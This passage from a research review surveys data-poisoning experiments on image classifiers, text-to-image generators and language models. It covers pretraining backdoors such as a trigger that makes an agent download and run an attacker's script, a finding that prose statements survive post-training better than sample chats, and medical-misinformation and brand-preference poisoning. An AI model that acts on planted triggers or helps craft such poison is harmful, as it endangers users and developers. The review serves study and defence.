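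Shan and colleagues also report that poisoning 250 concepts at once ruins the generator for unrelated requests. At 100 images per concept, this takes 25,000 poisoned images alongside 100,000 clean ones, so it is no longer a few-sample attack. They released the tool for artists who want to deter unlicensed training.

### Retests under common conditions

By 2020, researchers had tested the attacks on different networks, datasets and targets, so the success rates were hard to compare. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) reproduced four clean-label attacks in close to their original settings, then changed one setting at a time. The criticism came from within the field, as co-author Tom Goldstein had also worked on *Poison Frogs* and *Witches' Brew*.

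The first of the four attacks was feature collision. The second was the "convex polytope" attack from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu and colleagues, 2019), which surrounds the target with several poisoned images in feature space. The other two were backdoors whose poisoned images do not visibly contain the trigger. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, that Schwarzschild and colleagues measured, mostly over 100 trials.

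| Change from the original setting | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Standard training recipe | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Victim is ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Pixels change by at most 8 out of 255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Pretraining on a separate dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
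| Attacker does not know the network's design | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |
| Target image flipped left to right | 7 | 40 | – | – |

The entries for the convex polytope attack on ResNet-18 and the clean-label backdoor against an unknown design repeat the baseline, because the original settings already had those features. The main text gives 19% for the convex polytope attack under the standard recipe, but the appendix gives 12%.

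That recipe weakened the attacks most broadly. It includes data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of training images, which most developers use anyway. The separate dataset matters because three of the attacks had been presented as working on reused pretrained networks, but the networks they were tested on had been pretrained on data that overlapped with the data used afterwards. The last row shows a difficulty for attacks on physical objects. An attacker who wants a camera system to misread a car cannot know exactly which picture the camera will take, and mirroring the target image cut feature collision's success rate from 92% to 7%. Applying the pixel limit also revealed that some supposedly clean images were visibly distorted, including a poisoned image of a cat that was unrecognisable.

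Schwarzschild and colleagues also kept the poisoning rate at 1% of images while varying the dataset's size. As the dataset grew from 500 to 50,000 images, the convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%. The poisoning rate alone is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

*Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?* introduced a public benchmark for comparing attacks under the same conditions. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, the four older attacks succeeded 1–3% of the time and *Witches' Brew* 26%. When the victim reused a pretrained network that the attacker also had, the older four succeeded 5–33% of the time. Bullseye Polytope, a successor to the convex polytope attack, succeeded 85% of the time in that case, but only 8.5% when the attacker did not have the victim's network.

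Geiping and colleagues responded by adopting the benchmark. In their own runs, the attack succeeded about 30% of the time on average, but only 8% of the time on one of the three victim networks. When they crafted the poison against a mixture of all three designs, the average rose to 41% and the rate on that network rose to 35%. This approach assumes the attacker can guess which designs the victim might use.

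The benchmark and the response leave open whether an attacker could supply that many images. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that the most common source supplied 5 to 14 of the first 100 results. They calculate that in a dataset with 1,000 classes, an attacker who controlled a tenth of one class would control 0.01% of the data, a fifth of the smaller ImageNet budget in *Witches' Brew*.

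### Where the attacks stand

Most of the attacks in the retests had not been designed for the new conditions, so their low success rates are not upper limits. In one of Geiping and colleagues' tests, data augmentation by the victim cut the success rate of gradient matching from 100% to 32.5%, but the rate recovered to 91% when the attacker allowed for random crops and flips while making the poison. In the benchmark, feature collision's success rate against unfamiliar networks rose to 69% when the attacker used several models to craft the poison and supplied 250 of the 2,500 training images.

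More recent tests cover only parts of this subject. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) again found that backdoors succeeded at very high rates while leaving much of the clean accuracy intact, but it used three simple classifiers on small greyscale images, so it is weak evidence about deep networks. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) retested *Nightshade* by training a pretrained generator further on 10,000 images. The ordinary generator was easy to poison even when only a small share of the images was poisoned, but a version with a modified image encoder, which compresses pictures before the generator learns from them, resisted the attack. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) examines a system that tries to estimate *Nightshade*'s changes and subtract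 them.

For image-text models, the overview *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes follow-up attacks with optimised triggers and attacks on training that is spread across many computers. Defence research still uses the older attacks on classifiers as reference points. For example, *SAGE* (2026), which presents a method for cleaning poisoned training data, cites *Poison Frogs*, *Witches' Brew* and the benchmark.

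A successful experiment of this kind proves that an attack exists for one combination of network, training recipe, dataset and number of poisoned images. Repeating it 100 times with new targets and random starts gives a more precise success rate for that combination, but does not cover the variety of systems that companies train. Estimating typical risk would require testing a sample of those systems and finding out how often attackers can get their images into the training data.

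## Experiments that poison a language model's pretraining data

Carlini and Terzis's experiments on captioned images gave an early sign that a backdoor may need about the same number of poisoned samples regardless of the dataset's size. Language models are a harder test because their pretraining data can run to trillions of tokens, too many for anyone to read, and post-training may erase whatever an attacker planted. Few such experiments exist because each one requires training a language model from scratch, usually several times.

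Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to follow poison from pretraining through to a finished chatbot. They assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining tokens and nothing else. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, an open text collection, and placed the poisoned documents at random positions. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate good answers, and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches it to favour the better of two answers.

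Three of their four attacks were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat its own (possibly confidential) prompt, or comply with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and aimed to make the model tell every user, for example, that one brand of printer is better than another or that California is larger than Texas. The poisoned documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant. Because an attacker would not know the victim's chat format, Zhang and colleagues used the formats of five other models.

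The gibberish backdoor survived best. After both stages of post-training, poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of triggered prompts, and without the trigger their output was as coherent as a clean model's. The prompt-repeating backdoor also survived, and on every model except the smallest it revealed more of the prompt than a hand-written extraction attack did on a clean model. The false beliefs and brand preferences also persisted. The backdoor for harmful requests did not, since poisoned models gave unsafe answers about as often as clean ones. However, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex pattern.

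They then retrained all the models with less of the gibberish poison. The backdoor clearly survived post-training when 0.001% of tokens were poisoned, but not at 0.0001%. Since every model saw 100 billion tokens, 0.001% was always a million tokens, so the experiment could not show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned tokens mattered.

### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two. They borrowed the gibberish backdoor and trained models of four sizes from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of data. For each of these eight combinations of model size and dataset size, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained every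 version three times from different random starts, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of a real text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so a 250-document attack used 420,000 tokens of poison. The table shows the poison's share of the training data at each size.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poisoning rate with 250 documents (tokens) |
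|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

To measure success, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. They judged that an increase of 50 indicated noticeably degraded text. The increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

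The backdoor also appeared at similar points in training across model sizes. Halfway through training, each model had seen about half of its poisoned documents, but the larger models had seen far more clean text. The curves for different sizes still largely overlapped, especially with 500 poisoned documents.

These results support the claim that the required number of poisoned documents is nearly constant, but they only partly separate the effect of clean data from that of model size. Between the smallest and largest models, the clean data grew more than twentyfold, but so did the model. More clean data might weaken a backdoor while a larger model learns more from each poisoned document, and the two effects could cancel. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples. The runs with half and double the data change only the amount of clean text, but they cover a fourfold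 range on models of up to 2 billion parameters. The distinction may matter little to an attacker, because developers usually increase model size and data together.

The two sets of gibberish experiments also agree better than their headline figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues' attack failed with about 100,000 poisoned tokens and worked with a million, while Souly and colleagues' attack failed with about 168,000 and worked with 420,000. Both results are consistent with this payload needing a few hundred thousand tokens, although the documents differed and only Zhang and colleagues measured success after post-training.

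### How the poison is spread, and how it fades

A full pretraining run is expensive, so Souly and colleagues studied other factors by resuming the training of Pythia, a family of open models with published intermediate versions. They started with the 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through its training and planted the backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

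Again, the number of poisoned samples the model had seen explained most of the variation in success. The frequency of poisoned batches made little difference, but attacks that put more poisoned samples in each of those batches needed more samples in total. Souly and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. This would fit how training works, because all the samples in a batch share a single update, so ten poisoned samples in one batch may have less effect than one in each of ten batches. An attacker whose documents are scattered across the web would rarely have several in the same batch.

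In another test, the researchers trained on entirely poisoned batches, starting from the points in Pythia's original training run after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches. With the same learning rate, the attack succeeded after about four poisoned batches in each case, so the amount of clean text the model had already seen did not matter. However, four batches of 1,024 samples contain about 4,000 poisoned samples, many more than 250. The number of poisoned samples required may depend heavily on the payload and on how the poison is spread, even if it hardly changes with the size of the dataset.

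When training continued on clean text, the attack success rate fell slowly from almost 100% over at least 1,700 further steps. The speed of the decline depended on how the poison had been mixed in. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues drew no general rule because they had only three mixtures to compare. In a run with five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, the decline was roughly logarithmic, slowing as training went on. The backdoor also became more precise during clean training, as the model stopped responding to patterns that merely resembled the trigger.

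### What the 250-document result leaves out

Souly and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that they did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. They add in their ethics statement that they have not demonstrated a successful attack from start to finish.

A small simulation of safety training used a backdoored Pythia model that switched languages. Fine-tuning it on 2,000 German questions with English answers cut the attack success rate almost to zero, whether or not it had first been trained to follow instructions. This is encouraging for defenders but hard to generalise. The new examples directly opposed the backdoor's behaviour, and a developer who does not know about a backdoor would have such examples only by luck. The simulation also did not cover the models trained on 250 poisoned documents to produce gibberish.

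Some later work has missed this limit. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, cite both Souly and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues as showing that planted behaviour survives supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but only Zhang and colleagues showed this. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Souly and colleagues' result more accurately. It notes that the payload was gibberish rather than data theft, that the largest model was much smaller than the leading ones, and that the result does not prove 250 documents could install a complex behaviour in a leading model.

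### A backdoor that makes an agent run a command

Hu and colleagues addressed both gaps by using a more harmful payload and a full post-training pipeline. Their models were agents that answer a user's request with commands for the computer to run. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, and so can keep changing what the command does on the victim's machine even though the payload is fixed.

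They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. Post-training used clean data and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could check. The attacker did not know the post-training recipe or the agent's chat format.

One kind of trigger was a rare string of unusual characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The other was ordinary text, namely any file path containing a particular company's name. Such a path could appear on that company's computers without further action by the attacker.

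In the version of the attack that worked best, the final success rates of the 4-billion-parameter agents averaged 92.7% for ordinary text and 10.5% for the rare string. A prompt counted as a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries. The share of single tries that succeeded, reported in Hu and colleagues' appendix, is much lower. The table shows both measures, averaged over three training runs.

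| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary text, at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary text, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues defend the 32-try measure by arguing that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The measure is a fair way to judge the risk to a large group of users, but the single-try figure is closer to the risk each time an agent encounters the trigger.

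The two figures together also show how the successes are distributed. If every prompt had the same chance p of success on each try, the share with at least one success in 32 tries would be

1 − (1 − p)³²

If the rare string had a 1.8% chance of producing the command on every try, whatever the prompt, about 44% of prompts would have produced it at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so the successes came from a minority of prompts, on which the command appeared in roughly one try in six.

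The 32-try figure also varied a lot between training runs. It ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-text trigger, and from 3.8% to 20.0% for the largest model with the rare string.

Some of the gap between the triggers may come from the requests used to test them, because Hu and colleagues tested each trigger on different requests. They tested the ordinary-text trigger on requests to set up software or machines, where downloading and running a script is natural. They tested the rare string on unrelated tasks, such as checking files, and removed any request to download or install something.

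Their control tests support the claim that the poison caused the behaviour. Clean models never issued the malicious command, even when the prompt contained the trigger. When the trigger was removed from the rare-string tasks, poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of outputs, and they never issued it on a separate set of ordinary command-line requests. The controls did not include set-up requests with another company's path, so they do not show how closely the ordinary-text backdoor depends on the company's name.

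### Statements work better than examples

Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison. In the first, each document was a sample conversation in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command, much like Zhang and colleagues' poison. In the second, each document was prose, such as a note about a software change, that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact. The table shows the results for the prose documents. With sample conversations, the 32-try figures for the largest model were only 3.2% for ordinary text and 0.0% for the rare string.

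They suggest that clean conversations in post-training can overwrite a way of responding that the model learned from sample conversations, but that post-training on other subjects would not overwrite a fact it learned from a plain statement. They did not test this directly. If it is true, defence would be harder, because plain prose on a web page is harder to filter out than chat transcripts.

It also fits the way the backdoor developed. After pretraining, the rare string produced the malicious command for only 0.4% of prompts on the largest model, so a developer who tested for the backdoor at that stage would have found very little. After supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 13.1%. DPO left it about the same, and reinforcement learning lowered it slightly. Hu and colleagues explain the jump by the agent's chat format, which a newly pretrained model has not yet learned. Clean fine-tuning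 taught the model the format, which allowed the planted association to affect its output.

Hu and colleagues' documents contained the payload, so a developer who knew what to look for could search for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used gradients to craft text that taught a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared anywhere in the training data. Less than 0.005% of the tokens were poison, and scores on standard benchmarks did not fall. They designed the method to let a dataset's owner prove that someone had trained on the data, but it also means that searching for a payload cannot rule out a backdoor.

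### Agents with fewer poisoned documents

Hu and colleagues' attack at a poisoning rate of 0.1% used about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each, too many for a few-sample attack. They therefore repeated it on the largest model at lower rates, using the rare string and one training run per rate.

With 50,000 poisoned documents, or 0.01% of the tokens, the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 8 of 1,000 test prompts. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, it did so on 14. The single-try rates were 0.04% and 0.07%, and the higher rate amounts to about 22 malicious outputs among 32,000. Hu and colleagues attribute the higher result with less poison to chance. The agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor was probably still present, but these counts are too small to show how its strength depends on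 the amount of poison.

Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, in five runs that together covered both triggers and all three model sizes. Every run ended at 0.0%. This does not contradict Souly and colleagues' success with the same number, because Hu and colleagues' documents were much shorter (250 of them held about 50,000 tokens instead of 420,000) and their payload was a precise command that had to survive post-training. Their 2,500 documents held about as many tokens as Souly and colleagues' 250, and produced only the faint effect described above. Making an agent run an attacker's command seems to take far more poison than making a model produce gibberish.

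*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that clean reinforcement learning can strengthen an almost inactive backdoor, so a success rate close to zero is not necessarily safe. Its experiments planted the backdoor during fine-tuning. The paper argues that the stage should not matter as long as a dormant backdoor is present when reinforcement learning begins, but this is an inference for pretraining poison. In Hu and colleagues' experiments at 0.1%, reinforcement learning mostly left the backdoor unchanged or weakened it a little.

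Developers also increasingly add a stage of training on high-quality data between pretraining and post-training. Hu and colleagues left this stage out and say its effect on poison is unknown. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that further training on clean data would weaken a backdoor, though perhaps slowly.

### False beliefs without a trigger

An attacker who wants to mislead ordinary users does not need a trigger. Alber and colleagues (2025) studied this for medical misinformation in *Nature Medicine*. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where they work, the researchers added AI-written false medical text to the Pile, a widely used training dataset, and found that poisoning 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of harmful answers.

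Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the article as saying that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation took 2,000 false articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that at this poisoning rate, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information, and that the poisoned models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects the attack had not targeted.

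Standard tests missed the damage, as they do with backdoors. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses, reports that poisoning did not change the models' scores on language benchmarks. Alber and colleagues proposed checking answers against a database of established medical relationships. According to the review, this check caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

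TechSpot quotes Alber and colleagues as saying that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100 to generate. They reached 40,000 by keeping the poisoning rate at 0.001%. If only the number of poisoned articles mattered, 2,000 would still be enough. Souly and colleagues' result does not show which figure is right, because their backdoor used a trigger that clean text never contradicts. More clean text about vaccines should help counter misinformation about them, as more clean data did against *Nightshade*'s attempts to redefine common words.

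Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested a milder kind of false belief, a preference for one company over its rival. They mainly measured whether comments posted on web pages end up in training data, but they also trained models to see what such comments would do. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison for each of three pairs of companies came from 40 short question-and-answer texts. They tested each model by swapping the company names in 20 new texts per pair and checking which version the model assigned a higher probability.

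The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the poisoned models preferred the attacker's company than clean models of the same size did, before and after supervised fine-tuning on clean data.

| Model size (parameters) | 0.1% of tokens, before | 0.1% of tokens, after | 0.001% of tokens, before | 0.001% of tokens, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
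| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, all the models picked up a similar preference in pretraining, but the larger ones kept less of it after fine-tuning. The smallest retained about 40% of the effect, and the two largest less than 15%. When Graf and colleagues removed the chat labels from the poison, so that it read like an ordinary comment, the effect on the largest model disappeared after fine-tuning.

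The trend is weaker at 0.001%. Larger models started with a stronger preference, perhaps because a fixed rate gave the largest model 20 times as much poison as the smallest. The preference that remained after fine-tuning showed no clear pattern. With so few test questions, differences of two or three points could be noise.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Studies disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size, and expect the leading models to be at least as vulnerable, but Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of what the attacker had planted. Souly and colleagues found that attacks worked about equally well at every size. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the prompt-repeating backdoor, but saw no clear pattern for their other attacks.

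Halder and colleagues measured general damage rather than backdoors. The constant and the exponent in their fitted power law both grew with model size, so larger models could be more fragile than smaller ones under heavy poisoning but not under light poisoning.

Several differences between the two conflicting experiments could explain the disagreement, although none of these explanations has been tested. One difference is the trigger. Post-training data almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so post-training doesn't correct the planted response. A preference between two companies has no trigger, so post-training can correct it, and a larger model may lose more of the preference because it learns more from the same fine-tuning examples. However, Zhang and colleagues' planted beliefs survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, which is evidence against this explanation.

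The variety among the poisoned documents may also matter. Hu and colleagues generated about 500,000 documents on thousands of topics and in 50 styles, whereas Graf and colleagues had only 40 short texts for each pair of companies and must have repeated them many times to reach the same poisoning rate. A large model might memorise the repeated texts without forming a lasting general preference.

Another possible explanation is that Hu and colleagues measured ability as well as memory. Their agent had to write a working command in answer to a request, and a larger model may simply be better at acting on what it has learned. Graf and colleagues only compared the probabilities a model assigned to two sentences, which doesn't require that skill. The 32-try measure does not explain the disagreement, because Hu and colleagues' single-try rates also rose with model size.

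The training budgets differed too. Hu and colleagues gave every model 100 billion tokens in their main experiments, so the smallest saw about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. The small models therefore trained for much longer relative to their size, and may have lost the rare association during that training. In some additional runs, Hu and colleagues instead gave each model a dataset in proportion to its size. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the 32-try success rates were 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest.

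Each figure comes from a single run, and the middle one is higher than in any of the three main runs of the same model, although those runs used ten times as many poisoned documents. Chance may therefore explain much of the variation. Still, success did not rise steadily with model size when the dataset grew with the model and the number of poisoned documents stayed fixed. Neither group ran the other's attack on its own models, which would be the most direct way to tell whether the payload or the training set-up causes the difference.

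## Experiments that poison fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning a model costs far less than pretraining one, so researchers can keep the model fixed and change one condition at a time. But the results are easy to misread because the experiments involve three kinds of attacker with very different powers. An outsider slips samples into a dataset that someone else assembles, for example by working for a contractor that writes training examples. A customer pays an AI company to fine-tune its model on the customer's own data, and so chooses every example. A publisher fine-tunes a downloadable model and offers the modified version to other people.

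Only the outsider is limited in how many poisoned samples they can add. A customer or publisher needs fewer resources when a small number is enough, but either could use a million samples if ten were too few.

### Why a few examples are enough

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older chat model, on ten examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The training cost less than 20 cents, and afterwards the model complied with many kinds of harmful request that it had previously refused.

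Ten examples can't have taught the model how to answer all those requests. It must have learned how in pretraining, and safety training had only taught it to refuse. Fine-tuning led the model to answer requests it had been refusing.

A toy calculation shows how little training such a change may take. Suppose that the model either complies with a harmful request, with probability p, or refuses it, and that a single number z controls the choice:

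p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

If the model complies once in 1,000 times, its log-odds of complying, z, are about −6.9. Each training step on an example of compliance raises z by η × (1 − p), where η is the learning rate and p is the probability of complying. With η = 0.5, p exceeds one half after sixteen steps. A real model spreads this choice over many parameters, so the figure is only an illustration, but the model doesn't need to learn any chemistry or programming to make this change.

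To make this a backdoor, the attacker has to make the change depend on a trigger. Poisoned samples push the model towards complying when the trigger is present, while ordinary refusal examples keep p low when it is absent. This account also implies that a payload the model can't already produce should need more samples, which fits the difficulty Hu and colleagues had in teaching small models to issue a precise command.

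### An outsider's samples in a larger dataset

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested an outsider's attack in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many different tasks written as instructions. About 100 poisoned samples were enough to make models based on Google's T5 language models treat a phrase of the attacker's choice as negative, including in tasks the attacker had not poisoned.

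Experiments of this period left open whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues reviewed these experiments and found that none had varied the mixture of clean and poisoned data to see how success changed, and that many reported only the poisoned share.

Their own test did vary it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on three kinds of example:

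- harmless instructions with normal answers
- harmful questions with refusals
- poisoned samples, in which a harmful question is followed by the trigger and then a harmful answer

The number of refusals always matched the number of poisoned samples. The model saw each example once, in random order, and Souly and colleagues ran each combination five times. Attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect.

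This is better evidence about dilution than their pretraining experiments gave, because the model stayed the same while the clean data grew a hundredfold.

The models still refused harmful requests that came without the trigger or with a similar-looking one, and their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and found that the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, both for harmful requests and for the language-switching backdoor.

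Most of the added data was harmless instructions, which do not contradict the backdoor. A dataset with many examples of the model refusing triggered requests would be a harder test, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger has no reason to write such examples. Souly and colleagues also limit their conclusion to randomly ordered data. With batches of 32, the largest datasets took more than 3,000 training steps, so a few hundred poisoned samples would mostly have been in separate batches. This spread helps an attacker if, as Souly and colleagues suspect, a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn a backdoor.

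In *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 20 models, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on data containing a small share of poisoned examples. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, although the Gemma 2 family was an exception. Wan and colleagues had also found larger models more vulnerable.

Souly and colleagues consider this consistent with their own results. It also makes the fine-tuning evidence more uniform than the pretraining evidence, where Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted preference.

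### Why human-preference data took more poison

Rando and Tramèr (2023, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*) aimed for a similar payload but needed much more poisoned data. Their attacker helps produce the data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. The attacker adds the trigger to harmful requests and marks the harmful answer as the better one, aiming for a "universal" backdoor in which one trigger makes the model comply with any harmful request.

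*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rando and Tramèr's attack failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, 5% would be 5,000 samples.

The likely reason is that the poisoned samples do not train the chat model directly. They train a separate reward model r, which scores an answer y to a request x. For each comparison, training lowers the loss

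−log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The chat model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The attack therefore has to succeed at two stages. First, the reward model must learn to favour harmful answers when the trigger is present, including answers the attacker did not write. Then the trigger must appear during the chat model's reinforcement learning, and the chat model must sometimes respond with a harmful answer, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model produces.

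The toy model from before shows how much the last condition can matter. Training directly on a harmful answer pushes z upwards with strength 1 − p. Under reinforcement learning, the average push is

p × (1 − p) × (reward for complying − reward for refusing)

If the model complies once in 1,000 times and the rewards differ by 1, this push is 1,000 times weaker than the direct one. The gap would be smaller if the rewards differed more or the model refused less often at the start. RLHF also usually penalises the chat model for moving far from its starting point, which makes the attack harder.

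Rando and Tramèr's results fit this explanation. Mislabelling about 0.5% of the data was enough to make the reward model much worse at recognising harmful answers when the trigger was present, so most of the extra poisoned data was needed to carry the effect over to the chat model.

Still, the 5% threshold does not show that the proportion of poisoned comparisons matters more than their number in RLHF. Testing this would require keeping that number fixed while adding clean comparisons, as Souly and colleagues did for supervised fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the chat model on the comparisons without a reward model, may also lack this protection.

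### Clean data that strengthens a poison

In all of these experiments, clean data either weakened the poison or made little difference. But Clarke and colleagues found that some sets of poisoned samples have almost no effect alone and produce a strong backdoor once the developer mixes in clean data.

Their main experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has no visible connection to the trait. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for users with a particular first name, which was the trigger. The resulting poisoned samples contained only numbers. The clean samples were similar lists that the same model wrote, without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name.

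A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 poisoned samples never answered ordinary questions in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 clean samples, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time if the user had the trigger name, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned samples alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so longer training does not explain the change. Using twenty times as many poisoned samples without clean data raised the rate to at most 4.0%.

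The effect also appeared without subliminal learning. In one experiment, the poisoned samples used obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, and the clean samples used current ones. The payload was a tendency to answer unrelated questions as if in the 19th century. In another, a small image classifier trained on the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The experiment tested whether the patch would also make the classifier misclassify the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which were never poisoned.

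| Experiment | Poisoned samples | Clean samples added | Payload rate without them | Payload rate with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German, Qwen3-8B | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| 19th-century persona, Qwen3-8B | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misreading digits as 7, image classifier | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Suppose that the payload's strength is the sum of two weights, u for the task (continuing a list of numbers) and v for the trigger (the name). Poisoned samples contain both the task and the trigger, so they push u + v towards 1 without showing which of the two is responsible. Clean samples contain only the task and push u towards 0. Fine-tuning also tends to keep a model close to where it started, which has the same effect as a additional examples pushing u towards 0 and c examples pushing v towards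 0. When the clean samples match the poisoned ones closely, training minimises

n_p(u + v − 1)² + (n_c + a)u² + cv²

where n_p is the number of poisoned samples and n_c the number of clean ones. The solution for the trigger's weight is

v = 1 ÷ [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)]

An ordinary question from a user with that name contains the trigger but not the number task, so v alone determines the payload. Clarke and colleagues assume that c is much larger than a, because a name is a small part of the prompt and the model would have to change more to respond to it.

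With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, training on 5,000 poisoned samples alone gives v = 0.03, and the model associates the payload with the task. Adding 100,000 clean samples prevents that association and raises v to 0.76. With only 100 poisoned samples and the same clean data, v is 0.06, so the attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned samples. In the German experiment, that minimum was about 500 for Qwen3-8B with 100,000 clean samples.

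The effect depends on a relevant contrast between the clean and poisoned samples. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions cut the rate of German answers to 0%, while replacing half of them weakened the effect without removing it. The German answers also disappeared when Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every sample.

This may help to reconcile their findings with those of Souly and colleagues, whose datasets always included harmful questions without the trigger, paired with refusals. Those refusals already supplied the contrast, so harmless instructions would have added little. Neither group tested this explanation.

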